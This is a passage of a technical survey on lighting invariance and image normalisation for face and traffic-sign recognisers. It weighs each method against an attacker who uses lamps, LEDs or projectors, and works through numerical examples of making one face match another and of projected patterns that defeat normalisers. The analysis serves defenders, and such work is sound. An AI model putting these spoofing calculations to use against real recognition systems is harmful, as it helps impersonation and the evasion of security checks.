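The surface descends all the way towards the right-hand lamp, so no part of it shades another, and all three albedos are possible. (The paper's short example with the same two lamps has an equation and a solution that contradict each other, and both lack the minus sign.) Since I and J are both images of this object, an invariant must have the same value for both. The same steps work for any other pair of images with positive brightness, so the invariant has the same value for all such images.

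The surface need not be this steep. In *On the Effect of Illumination and Face Recognition*, Ho and Kriegman work through the proof with lamps 45° to either side, at (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The slope is then (I − J)/(I + J), which always lies between −1 and 1. For the three pixels above, the slopes are −1/3, 1/3 and 0, so the surface rises and falls gently.

For whole images and other pairs of lamps, removing the albedo gives

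(I S₂ − J S₁) · n = 0

This means that the arrow I S₂ − J S₁, which one can compute at every pixel, lies along the surface. Starting from a chosen height at the edge of the picture, one can trace a curve by following these arrows across it and adding up the changes in height. The curves from all the starting points together form the surface, and different heights along the edge give different surfaces. Each curve always moves forwards along S₂ and backwards along S₁, so the line between two points on it never runs parallel to either lamp's beam, and neither point can cast a shadow on the other. A suitable choice of heights along the edge prevents shadows between curves.

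The theorem requires both images to be smooth and nowhere completely black. This is a minor restriction, because a smooth image can approximate a real photograph as closely as one likes. Chen and colleagues also require S₁ + S₂ to have a sideways component. This looks like a mistake, since the two lamps in Ho and Kriegman's version violate that condition and the construction still works. The construction can fail when the sideways components of the two lamps point the same way. The conclusion about invariants holds either way, because it needs only one pair of lamps for which the construction works.

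Chen and colleagues extend the result to cases where light bounces from one part of the object to another, provided the invariant changes continuously with the image. If the object's albedo is ten times lower and the lamps are ten times stronger, the directly lit image stays the same but the bounced light becomes about ten times weaker. Repeating this change makes the bounced light negligible. The extended result applies to a face network's embedding because the embedding is continuous.

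A recogniser can still be accurate on faces. Ho and Kriegman point out that some matte surface could produce both a picture of Marilyn Monroe and one of Cary Grant, but that it is unlikely to look like a face. A network trained on faces can exploit the fact that such surfaces don't appear in practice. The theorem does rule out the claim that a recogniser ignores lighting for all objects. Such a claim must rely on some restriction on the objects or the lights, or on more than one photograph, and the defender should ask which.

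### Flat surfaces and the direction of the gradient

An exact invariant exists if the objects are restricted to flat ones. A flat matte sign has the same normal everywhere, so under a distant lamp its image is the albedo pattern multiplied by one number. The image gradient at a pixel points in the direction in which brightness rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. A stronger lamp lengthens the gradients without changing their direction, so, as Ho and Kriegman note, the gradients in two photographs of a flat object are parallel at every pixel.

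On a curved surface the gradient has two parts:

∇I = ρ (κ_u s_u u + κ_v s_v v) + (S · N) ∇ρ

Here u and v are the directions in which the surface bends most and least, κ_u and κ_v (kappa) measure how sharply it bends in each, and s_u and s_v are the light's components in those directions. Moving the lamp can change the direction of the bracketed term, which comes from the surface's shape, but it changes only the length of the last term, which comes from markings on the surface.

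How far the image gradient turns when the light moves depends on the surface's curvature. If the albedo is constant and the surface bends four times as sharply along u as along v, a lamp with sideways components (0.5, 0.5), 45° from u, produces a gradient proportional to (2, 0.5), only 14° from u. Moving the lamp to (0.5, −0.5) turns the light's sideways direction by 90° but the gradient by only 28°. On a cylinder, which bends in only one direction, the gradient is always perpendicular to the axis. The gradient can still reverse, however. On the first surface, moving the lamp to (−0.5, 0.5) makes the gradient proportional to (−2, 0.5), which points almost opposite to the original.

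The direction of the gradient is therefore stable but not invariant. To measure how stable it is, Chen and colleagues photographed 20 objects, including folded cloth, cups and a keyboard, under each of 64 flashes on a dome. They compared more than 20 million gradient samples. Two photographs of the same object most often had the same gradient direction at a given pixel, whichever flashes lit them.

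They used the measurements to build a face recogniser. For each pixel, it looks up how probable the difference in gradient direction between two pictures would be if both showed the same person, then multiplies these probabilities together. The test used ten people, each photographed under 45 lights, with one frontally lit picture per person for enrolment. The recogniser made no errors with lamps up to 50° off the camera's axis, and 1.4% errors, roughly two photographs, between 50° and 77°. Comparing pixels directly gave an error rate of 65.0% in the 50° to 77° range.

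This is a strong result from one enrolment picture and a table of probabilities compiled from household objects. But the task was easy, since the system only had to pick the right person out of ten and never had to reject a stranger. Multiplying the probabilities also treats neighbouring pixels as independent, which Chen and colleagues call obviously incorrect. Their probability model assumes the light is equally likely to come from any direction, which is a greater problem for a defender because an attacker will choose the direction that reverses the most gradients.

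The stability also doesn't extend to the gradient's length, which changes drastically with the direction of the light. Ordinary edge detectors keep only the long gradients, which helps explain why so few edges appeared in both of the differently lit face photographs in Belhumeur and Kriegman's example. Gradient-based preprocessing has the same problem.

All these results assume that the light is the same across the surface. If an attacker projects a pattern, S varies from point to point, and the gradient gains a third term, ρ N · ∇S. On a blank white wall the other two terms are zero, so the attacker controls every gradient in the image.

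### All the images of one face

A recogniser can store every way lighting could change each enrolled object's appearance and check whether a new picture matches one of them, instead of looking for one number that never changes. Anna's three-patch face, which the crude recogniser mistook for Beth's under a side lamp, shows how much this helps.

Call the brightness of Anna's left cheek, forehead and right cheek L, F and R. Her cheeks turn equally far to either side, so the light's sideways component cancels when one adds L and R. With her albedos, this gives

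L + R = (4/3) F

as long as no patch is in shadow, for any number of distant lamps in any directions. Her image under the side lamp was 0.00, 0.36 and 0.48, which fits exactly. Could it be Beth? If Beth's face has the same shape, her albedos impose a different rule. When distant lamps leave her left cheek dark but light her forehead, her right cheek must be at least 2.8 times as bright as her forehead. In Anna's image it is 1.33 times as bright, so the picture can't be of Beth, even though its similarity to Beth's enrolled picture was 0.99.

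Belhumeur and Kriegman call the set of all images of an object under distant lamps its illumination cone. It is a cone in the mathematical sense, because brightening an image in the set, or adding two images from it, gives another image in the set. They list each pixel's albedo times its normal as a row of a matrix B, so that one lamp s gives the image

x = max(Bs, 0)

and several lamps give the sum of such images. For a convex matte object (one with no hollows, so that it can't cast shadows on itself), they prove that a finite number of lamp positions generates the whole cone. Three photographs can be enough to work it out, without anyone having to know where the lamps were. Some objects need up to five, because every visible point has to be lit in at least three of the pictures.

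In the test with ten people, a recogniser that used cones without cast shadows had a 9.3% error rate for lamps between 50° and 77° off the camera's axis. Adding cast shadows to the model reduced this to zero. Shadows cast by features such as the nose evidently matter a good deal when the light comes from the side. The comparison with the gradient method isn't quite fair, since the cones came from several enrolment pictures of each person.

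A cone can be complicated, with as many dimensions as the object has different surface directions, but it is also nearly flat. A matte patch adds up light from half of all directions, giving most weight to light from straight ahead, so fine detail in the lighting averages out. Basri and Jacobs made this precise with spherical harmonics, a set of standard patterns on a sphere that run from coarse to fine, much as the harmonics of a musical note run from low to high. The weighting max(cos θ, 0), where θ is the angle between the light and the normal, consists almost entirely of coarse patterns. As Ho and Kriegman report, the nine coarsest carry more than 99% of its energy (the total of its squared values). This gives the approximation

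I ≈ l₁I₁ + l₂I₂ + … + l₉I₉

The nine images I₁ to I₉ depend only on the object. At a point with albedo ρ and normal (x, y, z), their values are ρ multiplied by each of 1, x, y, z, xy, xz, yz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1, apart from fixed scale factors. The numbers l₁ to l₉ describe the light.

Real faces are neither perfectly matte nor convex, yet three basic images accounted for over 97% of the energy in 45 differently lit photographs of one face. *Analytic PCA construction* partly explains why so few basic images are needed.

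*Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability in images* (2002) shows that the importance of each pattern in a single photograph depends on which surface directions the camera can see. Cast shadows increase the number of patterns needed, though only a little according to *Nine Points of Light*.

This is the most encouraging result about distant lamps for a defender. However many lamps the attacker sets up, he controls only about nine numbers describing the shading of a matte, roughly convex face, few enough for a computer to search thoroughly. Those nine numbers can still be enough for dodging, as Anna's side lamp showed. A projector, by contrast, can set a separate value for each of the 12,544 pixels in a 112 by 112 face image.

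The projector also moves the attacker's image outside her own cone. Under the front lamp, Anna's image is 0.40, 0.60 and 0.40. If a projector adds 0, 1.4 and 2.4 to the three patches, the image becomes 0.40, 2.00 and 2.80, exactly five times Beth's enrolled image of 0.08, 0.40 and 0.56. If the exposure is short enough to avoid clipping, the similarity between the two images is 1.00, and Anna's image lies inside Beth's cone.

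A plain lamp held close to the face violates the assumption less severely. When the lamp is half a metre from the nose, a point 10 centimetres further back receives only 69% as much light as the nose does at the same angle. When the lamp is five metres away, the point receives 96% as much.

### Colour, for a restricted class of lights

The colour of a single pixel can provide a quantity that stays constant when the light changes, provided the light belongs to a narrow family. In *Removing Shadows from Images*, Finlayson, Hordley and Drew assume a matte surface, a camera whose red, green and blue sensors each respond to a narrow band of wavelengths, and Planckian light. Planckian light has the spectrum of a hot glowing body, so its colour depends only on its temperature T. Daylight and the light from tungsten bulbs come close to this.

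Dividing the red and blue readings by the green one cancels the light's intensity. Taking logarithms then gives

log(R/G) = a + (e_R − e_G)/T and log(B/G) = b + (e_B − e_G)/T

where a and b depend on the surface and the camera, and the e terms depend only on the wavelengths the sensors respond to. As the temperature changes, the point with these two coordinates moves along a straight line, and the line has the same direction for every surface. Measuring only the position at right angles to that direction removes the temperature.

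For sensors at 610, 540 and 450 nanometres, the invariant is proportional to

g = log(R/G) + 0.574 log(B/G)

Going from daylight at 6,500 kelvin to a warm bulb at 3,000 kelvin raises log(R/G) by 0.549 and lowers log(B/G) by 0.957. The quantity g = log(R/G) + 0.574 log(B/G) doesn't change, because 0.574 × 0.957 = 0.549. But if an attacker shines a green LED that doubles the green reading, both logarithms fall by 0.693 and g falls by 1.09. Repainting the surface to reflect twice as much red would change g by only 0.693. An attacker who knows about this defence can therefore defeat it by picking a colour that no hot body emits.

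The method looks more promising against shadows. An outdoor shadow blocks the sun and leaves the bluer skylight, so it changes both the intensity and the colour of the light, and g removes both changes. In a photograph by Finlayson and colleagues, the shadows of two people on a lawn and footpath effectively disappear from the invariant image. Mixtures of sunlight and lamplight aren't strictly Planckian, but the researchers found that the method tolerated them. It needs calibration for each camera, which one can do by photographing a fixed outdoor scene over a day.

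The invariant g doesn't distinguish between white, grey and black surfaces, because they all have the same ratios of red, green and blue. On a speed-limit sign, using g would remove the black digits along with the shadow. It can help a sign reader find the red border, but the reader needs something else to tell 30 from 80.

Gevers and Smeulders (1999), in *Color-based object recognition*, compared several colour invariants by matching 70 test pictures of household objects against a database of 500. Under white light, the best invariant ranked the correct object first 97% of the time. It divides the differences between the three colour readings by the overall size of those differences, which cancels both shading and highlights. When they simulated redder or bluer light by rescaling the colour channels, even slight changes sharply reduced the accuracy of this invariant and nearly all the others.

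The exception compares two neighbouring pixels, 1 and 2:

m = (R₁ G₂) / (R₂ G₁)

A lamp that is twice as red doubles both R₁ and R₂, so the factor cancels. A neutral grey shadow across pixel 2 also cancels, because it reduces R₂ and G₂ equally. This ratio was slightly less accurate under white light, with 89% correct, but the change of colour hardly affected it. However, a projected pattern with a coloured edge between the two pixels changes the ratio even when the object stays the same. The ratio also can't detect a border between black and white. Gevers and Smeulders discarded dark and nearly colourless pixels before matching, which was reasonable for bright toys but would remove much of a road sign.

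A defender who knows the lamp's colour can remove highlights from an image. On many materials, such as plastic and fruit skin, a highlight has the lamp's colour, while the light reflected from beneath the surface is tinted by the material. Zickler, Mallick and colleagues, in *Color Subspaces as Photometric Invariants*, therefore rotate the red, green and blue axes until one of them lines up with the lamp's colour. The other two channels then contain no highlights but still show the shading. An attacker's lamp of a different colour adds highlights to those channels. If the defender knows that colour too, one channel remains free of both lamps' highlights, but a third lamp with an independent colour leaves no such channel. Clipped pixels also break the method, and clipping is most likely in highlights.

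### Several photographs under different lamps

The theorem applies only to pairs of images. Ho and Kriegman explain this limit by comparing the number of unknown functions with the number of images. Two unknown functions, height and albedo, describe a matte surface. Each image supplies one known function, so one can expect some surface to fit two images, but in general no surface fits three.

With three known lamps, each pixel gives three equations for the three components of ρN, the albedo times the normal. The equations have exactly one solution if no lamp leaves the pixel in shadow and the lamps don't all lie in one plane with the object. The system can then compute the albedo and orientation at every point, and neither depends on which lamps it used. If the three photographs don't all show the same object, the normals usually won't fit together into a continuous surface, so the system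 can detect that something is wrong.

Dividing the brightness of one photograph by that of another at each pixel cancels the albedo, as the worked example showed, so the ratio depends only on the lamps and the surface's orientation. This helps detect spoofs because the ratio varies across a real face but is constant across a flat print.

These methods suit a door or a border gate, where the operator controls the lamps and the person stands still for a moment, but not a car that reads signs as it passes. If an attacker adds steady light, the system can take another photograph with its own lamps off and subtract that image from the others. Light that changes between exposures can't be removed this way, and it also introduces errors into the equations.

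### Assumptions and the light that breaks them

| What stays constant | What it assumes | Attack light that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A discriminative function of one image, for all matte objects | No such function exists | One distant lamp in a different position |
| Gradient direction on a flat object | Matte surface, the same light across it | A shadow's edge, a projected pattern, a close torch |
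| Gradient direction on a curved object (approximately) | Strong markings or bending mostly in one direction; lamp direction not chosen by an opponent | A lamp placed to reverse the gradients; a projected pattern |
| Membership of the illumination cone | Matte, convex object; distant lamps; fixed pose; several enrolment pictures | A projector; a close lamp; a side lamp if the model omits cast shadows |
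| The nine basic images (approximately) | Matte, convex object; distant lamps | A projector; a close lamp; an obstacle that shades part of the object |
| One-number colour invariant | Planckian light, narrow-band sensors, calibrated camera, no clipping | A green or magenta LED; a coloured projection |
| Colour ratio of neighbouring pixels | Light of the same colour on both pixels; coloured surfaces; narrow-band sensors | A coloured pattern with sharp edges |
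| Channels without highlights | Known lamp colour, no clipping | A lamp of another colour; a lamp bright enough to saturate the sensor |
| Albedo and normal from three photographs | Matte, motionless object; three known lamps; no shadows | Light that flickers or moves between exposures |

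## Normalising an image before recognition

Most recognisers receive a single photograph taken in uncontrolled light, so they can't use methods that need several known lamps. Many designers instead add normalisation, a fixed computation that reduces the effect of lighting on an image before recognition. It needs no training pictures and works with any recogniser. Štruc describes and tests 15 normalisers in *Photometric Normalization Techniques for Illumination Invariance*. He prefers normalisation to searching for invariant features because of the proof that no feature can both distinguish objects and be unaffected by lighting. But the proof also applies to normalised images, so every normaliser depends on some assumption about the light, which an attacker can try to violate.

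### Slow light and fine detail

Most of the methods start from the model

I(x, y) = R(x, y) L(x, y)

where I is the image, R is the reflectance and L is the light at each point. For a matte surface, R is the albedo and L is the shading, S · N. To separate the two factors, normalisers usually assume that L changes slowly across the picture and that sharp edges come from R. The normaliser then treats broad changes in brightness as light and fine ones as the object.

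For example, four patches in a row might sit first under a lamp whose light fades by 10% from each patch to the next, and then under a projected pattern.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Each patch divided by the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albedo | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3, 0.33, 3 |
| Fading light | 100 | 90 | 81 | 72.9 | |
| Resulting pixels | 20 | 54 | 16.2 | 43.74 | 2.7, 0.3, 2.7 |
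| Projected light | 150 | 50 | 150 | 50 | |
| Resulting pixels | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1, 1, 1 |

Normalisation can remove light that varies gradually across an object, but not light that varies as finely as the object's own detail. The fading light leaves the ratios between neighbouring pixels within 10% of their true values, while the projected light erases the pattern. No later computation can recover it, because a plain grey object in even light would produce the same four pixels. In a room that already supplies 50 units of light, the attacker only has to add 100 to the two dark patches.

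A normaliser that removes the shading L also discards useful information about the shape of a face, such as how round the cheeks are, even when nobody is attacking. L carries this information because it depends on the surface normals.

### Scaling the colour channels

The simplest correction deals only with the colour of the light. Von Kries scaling, named after a nineteenth-century physiologist, divides each colour channel by its own number:

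R′ = R / e_R, G′ = G / e_G, B′ = B / e_B

Here R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue readings, and the three e values are the readings a white surface would give under the same light. The difficult step is estimating the e values. The grey-world method averages each channel over the picture and uses the three averages as the estimate. It assumes that one colour of light covers the whole scene and that the scene's own colours average out to grey.

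The second assumption often fails for signs. Suppose three quarters of a cropped picture is red paint, with readings of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), and the rest is white, with (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). The channel averages are 0.65, 0.275 and 0.275. After division, the white area becomes (1.23, 2.91, 2.91), which is a strong cyan. Doubling the red in the light would leave this result unchanged, as intended, but the colours are wrong under every light.

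The region over which the method averages matters most in practice. In a tight crop of a face, the average is mostly the person's skin colour, so dividing by it discards a clue to identity. Averaging over the whole frame avoids this but lets an attacker change the face's normalised colours by lighting the background. If a red lamp on the wall behind him raises the frame's average red by a quarter, every normalised red value on his face falls by a fifth, even though none of the lamp's light reaches it.

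Ditzel, Jaziri and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks*, estimated the light from the white areas of traffic signs, applied von Kries scaling, and then removed brightness as well by computing

r = R / (R + G + B) and g = G / (R + G + B)

A network trained on r and g recognised 90.1% of German traffic signs of 43 types, against 98.6% for a network trained on the ordinary pictures. Like other colour invariants, r and g don't distinguish black digits from a white background. When the team merged the 43 types into seven groups by colour and shape, the scores were 98.9% with r and g and 99.6% with the ordinary pictures.

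### Histogram equalisation

Histogram equalisation spreads the pixel values evenly over the available range. It counts how many pixels have each grey level, then replaces level i with the fraction of pixels at or below it:

i_new = (n₀ + n₁ + … + n_i) / N

where n_j is the number of pixels at level j and N is the total. The last step rescales the result to the range from 0 to 255. Only the order of the pixels from dark to bright matters. A longer exposure or a different gamma curve therefore has no effect, as long as clipping or rounding doesn't make different values equal.

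Equalisation assumes that the light changes every pixel by the same curve, but uneven light changes different pixels differently. In even light of 100, the four patches have pixel values of 20, 60, 20 and 60, and equalisation gives 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. In the fading light, it gives 0.5, 1, 0.25 and 0.75. The two dark patches have the same albedo, and their values differed by only 3.8 before equalisation, but afterwards they differ by a quarter of the scale.

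Local histogram equalisation handles uneven light better than equalising the whole image at once. It divides the image into tiles, equalises each using its own histogram, and blends the results to hide the seams. Tile size is critical. Large tiles leave some of the uneven light in place, while small ones can turn faint sensor noise on a smooth cheek into strong texture. A common version caps the count at each grey level before summing the counts, which limits how far the method can stretch the contrast.

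The global method loses the size of brightness differences but keeps their order. The local method can lose the order as well, because it does not compare hair in one tile with skin in another.

### Retinex and the self-quotient image

Retinex methods take their name from Land and McCann's theory of how people perceive stable colours under changing light. The basic version estimates the light by blurring the photograph, then takes logarithms and subtracts the estimate:

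R′ = log I − log(K ∗ I), with K(x, y) = k exp(−(x² + y²)/c²)

The star stands for blurring, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. K gives the weights, and k makes them add up to one. The width c sets which changes in brightness count as slow. A small c flattens nearly everything, while a large one leaves the picture almost unchanged. Štruc reports that there is no rule for choosing c and that people find it by trial and error.

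Here the blur is a plain average over three neighbouring patches. In the fading light, patch 2 has a reading of 54 and a local average of 30.07, a ratio of 1.80. In even light, the ratio would be 60/33.33, also 1.80. For patch 3, the ratio is 0.427 in the fading light and 0.429 in even light. Retinex has therefore removed almost all of the fading.

Dividing by the local average does worse at the edge of a shadow. Suppose a plain surface gives the readings 50, 50, 50, 10, 10, 10 because a shadow covers its right half. The division gives 1 everywhere except at the two patches next to the edge, which come out as 1.36 and 0.43. The result has a bright line beside a dark one where the object has no markings. Štruc calls such errors halos. Averaging the results for several widths c reduces them. Another remedy is to smooth the picture in 15 to 20 small steps that give little weight to neighbours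 across a strong edge.

The self-quotient image divides the photograph by a blurred copy,

Q = I / (K ∗ I)

and changes K from place to place. Within each window, the method sorts the pixels into those above the window's mean and those at or below it, then blurs using only the larger group. At the shadow's edge, the third patch has the window 50, 50, 10. The larger group averages 50, so Q is 1. The fourth patch also gets 1, and the shadow disappears.

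But skin next to dark hair in even light could give the same six readings, and the method would erase the hairline too. All methods in this family risk losing the identity information carried by large areas whose albedo makes them darker or lighter than their surroundings. The other methods differ mainly in how they define "slow". One takes the logarithm of the picture, writes it as a sum of cosine waves from coarse to fine, and discards the 18 to 25 coarsest waves that follow the overall average.

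### The Tan–Triggs chain

Xiaoyang Tan and Bill Triggs combined several of these ideas in a sequence that became a standard preprocessing step for faces. It has three main stages:

1. Raise each pixel to the power γ, usually 0.2. This expands the differences in dark areas and compresses those in bright ones.
2. Blur the result once with a narrow Gaussian filter (standard deviation about 1 pixel) and once with a wider one (about 2 pixels), and subtract the second from the first. This removes broad shading and some of the finest noise.
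3. Rescale the filtered image J so that its overall contrast is always about the same.

The rescaling in stage 3 has three steps:

J ← J / (mean |J|^a)^(1/a)

J ← J / (mean min(|J|, τ)^a)^(1/a)

J ← τ tanh(J/τ)

The usual settings are a = 0.1 and τ = 10. The small exponent a and the cap τ keep a few extreme values, such as highlights, from dominating the average. The last step compresses the result into the range from −τ to τ.

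The chain assumes that light changes little across the width of the wider blur, and that the shadows still contain detail for the first stage to bring out. The first stage can't help where the sensor recorded zeros. The width of the wider blur has the most influence, because increasing it keeps more of the face's broad structure but also more of the shading. The chain discards skin tone, the overall modelling of the face and the absolute strength of its contrast.

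Tan and Triggs (2010) combined their preprocessing with texture features in *Enhanced Local Texture Feature Sets for Face Recognition Under Difficult Lighting Conditions*. On a hard test from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a large American evaluation, the full system accepted 88.1% of rightful users at a threshold that let through 0.1% of impostors. It still rejected about one rightful user in eight, which was half the previous best error rate.

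### Gradient faces

The gradient's direction is fairly stable when the light changes, as Chen and colleagues measured on household objects. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2009), in *Face Recognition Under Varying Illumination Using Gradientfaces*, use it to replace the picture altogether. The procedure smooths the photograph slightly, computes the brightness differences I_x across and I_y up the picture at each pixel, and keeps only the angle

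θ = atan2(I_y, I_x)

where atan2 gives the direction of the arrow (I_x, I_y) over the full circle. The method assumes that neighbouring pixels receive almost the same light. Differences of 3 and 4 then give an angle of 53° however bright the lamp is. But a projected pattern that darkens towards the right and contributes −6 to I_x turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), and the angle jumps to 127°.

The amount of smoothing needs careful choice. Using only the gradient's angle, and not its length, gives a faint crease as much weight as an eyebrow, and on smooth skin the angle is mostly noise. More smoothing suppresses this noise, but also narrow features such as eyelashes and wrinkles.

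### Recognition rates on the Yale face sets

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the Yale Face Database B, which shows ten people under 64 flashes, or on Extended Yale B, which has 38 people. Both sets have five subsets, based on the angle between the flash and the camera's axis: below 12°, 20° to 25°, 35° to 50°, 60° to 77°, and above 77°. Researchers usually enrol everyone with the frontally lit pictures in subset 1 and test recognition on the other four subsets.

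Štruc used the ten-person set and a simple recogniser that represents each face as ten numbers. To see how much accuracy is lost by normalising images taken in good light, he also tried each method on XM2VTS, a set of 295 people photographed under controlled conditions. The last column gives the average of the false match and false non-match rates on XM2VTS, so lower is better.

| Normalisation | Subset 3, % correct | Subset 4, % correct | Subset 5, % correct | Error in good light, % |
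|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 42.1 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| Histogram equalisation | 99.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 6.6 |
| Retinex, one width | 99.2 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 10.7 |
| Retinex, several widths | 94.2 | 71.4 | 66.8 | 10.8 |
| Retinex with edge-aware smoothing | 100 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 8.6 |
| Self-quotient image | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 9.6 |
| Cosine waves, coarsest removed | 95.0 | 59.3 | 42.6 | 11.3 |

The methods greatly improve recognition under extreme side light, but ten of the eleven that Štruc tested from the Retinex family and its relatives made it worse in good light. He attributes this to the loss of broad brightness information that the recogniser needs. Simple brightening can also reduce accuracy. Taking the logarithm of each pixel cut it from 93.3% to 67.5% on subset 3.

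Applying histogram equalisation after the other normaliser recovered much of the loss. Applying it first would amplify noise that the next step keeps. Six of the 11 methods then had a lower error in good light than no normalisation. Histogram equalisation alone is a fairer baseline, with an error of 6.6%, and only three combinations beat it, none by more than 0.2 points. A defender whose camera rarely operates in extreme light has little reason to use anything more elaborate than histogram equalisation.

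Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel (2016) provide the most useful Extended Yale B figures for face networks in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition*. They tested VGG-Face, a network trained on 2.6 million web photographs, and a much smaller network called Lightened CNN, then repeated the tests on the two hardest subsets with normalised images. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) report the most recent results, for subsets 4 and 5 only, in *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression*. Their method, H2H-GLRSR, doesn't use a deep network. It summarises the directions of gradients and curvature in small cells of the image and represents each test face as a combination of a few enrolled faces. They compared it with eight earlier methods, including ID-NMR, which also uses gradients.

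| Method, % correct | Subset 2 | Subset 3 | Subset 4 | Subset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 100 | 92.3 | 52.4 | 18.3 |
| VGG-Face, normalised pictures | – | – | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Lightened CNN | 82.4 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Lightened CNN, normalised pictures | – | – | 26.3 | 24.9 |
| Seven regression methods without gradients | – | – | 76.8 to 91.6 | 28.8 to 49.0 |
| ID-NMR | – | – | 98.4 | 99.4 |
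| H2H-GLRSR (2025) | – | – | 99.8 | 99.3 |

On subset 5, the big difference in accuracy is between methods that use gradients and those that don't. Li, Ji and colleagues credit the curvature information for their result, but ID-NMR had already reached 99.4% without it, and the two methods differ on this subset by about one photograph in 722. H2H-GLRSR also processes all the test pictures together to look for errors they share, so the published figures don't show how well it would work with a door camera, where visitors arrive one at a time.

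How well a fixed normaliser works depends a good deal on the recogniser used with it. *ALCN* (2020) cites an earlier comparison of 13 fixed normalisers on Extended Yale B, in which the best of them reached 59.3% with one classical recogniser and 78.0% with another. The learned normaliser in *ALCN* reached 70.5% and 98.6% with the same two recognisers.

A score near 100% on Extended Yale B is weak evidence of security. The dataset has no attackers, no colour and no variety of cameras. One flash at a time lights a cooperative person who holds still in a fixed rig, so apart from the edges of cast shadows, the light varies across the face as gradually as the normalisers assume. High scores also don't carry over to ordinary photographs. H2H-GLRSR got only 74.5% right on web pictures of 100 people from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset. *Illumination Normalization via Merging Locally Enhanced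 Textures for Robust Face Recognition* (2019) similarly states that most normalisers do very well in controlled lighting but fall short elsewhere.

### Normalisation in front of deep networks

Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel attribute VGG-Face's very low accuracy on subset 5 to its training pictures, which were mostly reasonably well-lit photographs of celebrities. Normalisation makes the extreme pictures look more like those photographs. It more than quadrupled accuracy on that subset, but the network still misidentified nearly a quarter of the faces. The researchers normalised only subsets 4 and 5, so their experiment doesn't show whether normalisation would have reduced accuracy on the well-lit subsets, where the network made few or no errors.

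*Evaluating color texture descriptors under large variations of controlled lighting conditions* (2015) found a similar benefit for materials. Applying a Retinex method before a general-purpose network improved texture recognition by 5% when the colour or direction of the light changed. Normalisation mostly did not help hand-designed features, many of which already tolerated such changes.

These networks were trained on ordinary pictures and received normalised ones only afterwards. Ditzel and colleagues instead trained networks on normalised pictures of traffic signs from the start. Besides r and g, they tried local binary patterns, which record which of each pixel's neighbours are darker than it. Like histogram equalisation, this keeps only the order of brightness, but within a tiny neighbourhood. With the full training set, the network for local binary patterns scored 98.0% and a combination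 of both inputs 98.2%, slightly below the plain network's 98.6%. When training pictures were capped at between 5 and 100 per sign, a version of the combination that gave less weight to unreliable colour readings did better than the plain network. Normalisation seems to make up for missing training examples, so it becomes less useful as the training set grows.

Today's face recognisers are trained on far larger and more varied sets of pictures than VGG-Face was, so the benefit of normalising may have shrunk, or normalising may even make recognition worse. No published test seems to have compared a current face recogniser with and without these normalisers in both good and extreme light. A defender needs to run that comparison on pictures from the actual camera, and should include a version of the recogniser retrained on normalised pictures if possible.

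Normalisation that works on the cropped face cannot prevent failures in face detection, because it has no input until the detector finds a face. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) describes an evaluation in which poor lighting significantly raised the error rates of face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### An attacker who knows the normaliser

No adaptive lighting attack on any of these normalisers seems to have been published, so there is no measured success rate, but the calculations above show what an attacker would try. If the attacker raises the light on the two dark patches to 450 and leaves the others at 50, the pixels become 90, 30, 90 and 30. An object with albedos 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 would produce exactly the same pixels in even light, so a normaliser would pass on a clean picture of the wrong object.

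A projector attack such as OPAD would need only a small change to find a harmful pattern for a real recogniser. The attacker inserts the normaliser between the predicted photograph and the recogniser, then searches as before. A white-box search can easily work backwards through blurring, logarithms and division. Histogram equalisation is harder because its output changes in jumps, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation during the search or use a method that needs only the recogniser's outputs.

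Normalisation can help an attacker in dark areas, because the output of a ratio-based normaliser depends on the relative change in brightness. A projection too faint to matter on the lit side of a face may therefore matter on the shadowed side.

Normalisation takes away an attacker's easiest options because it largely removes broad gradients and soft-edged patches of light. He then has to use detail finer than the normaliser's blur, which requires a sharper focus, better alignment and a steadier target. The same limit applies to shadows. If a sign 60 centimetres wide covers 60 pixels, sunlight blurs the edge of a shadow over about 1 pixel when the obstacle is a metre away and about 18 pixels when it is 20 metres away. A Retinex filter a few pixels wide would remove most of the distant obstacle's shadow edge and leave a halo around the near one's. Tests of a normalised system should therefore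 include patterns both coarser and finer than the filter, because coarse patterns alone will make the defence look much stronger than it is.

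## Converting an image to a standard lighting

Canonicalisation converts an image into an ordinary-looking picture of the same object under a standard light. The system compares many corrected versions of the image, for example with different brightness or colour, and picks the one that best fits the standard. This version, called the image's canonical form, is the only one passed to the recogniser. A normaliser, by contrast, may return something that no longer looks like a photograph, such as a map of gradient directions, which a network trained on photographs may handle badly.

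### Picking one version of each image

Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, set out the general method. Let T be the set of allowed transformations, and let the energy E be a function that gives every picture a number. For an image x, the canonicaliser finds

h(x) = the t in T for which E(t(x)) is smallest

and applies it to x. With a recogniser f, the output of the whole system is f(h(x)(x)).

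The search returns the same picture for every version of x if T contains the inverse of each transformation and every combination of them, and if only one version of x has the lowest energy. Suppose y = s(x) is a relit version of x. Any version t(y) of y is also a version of x, because it equals t(s(x)). Any version t(x) of x is also a version of y, because it equals t(s⁻¹(y)). The two images therefore have the same set of versions, so the search ends at the same picture from either one. The argument holds for any recogniser and any energy with a unique minimum among those versions.

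Division by the mean is a simple case. T contains every multiplication by a positive number k, and the energy is

E(kx) = (km − 1)²

where m is the mean of the image's pixels. The smallest energy is 0, at k = 1/m. Pixels of 100 and 200 have a mean of 150 and become 0.667 and 1.333. At a gain of 1.2 the pixels are 120 and 240, the mean is 180, and the results are again 0.667 and 1.333.

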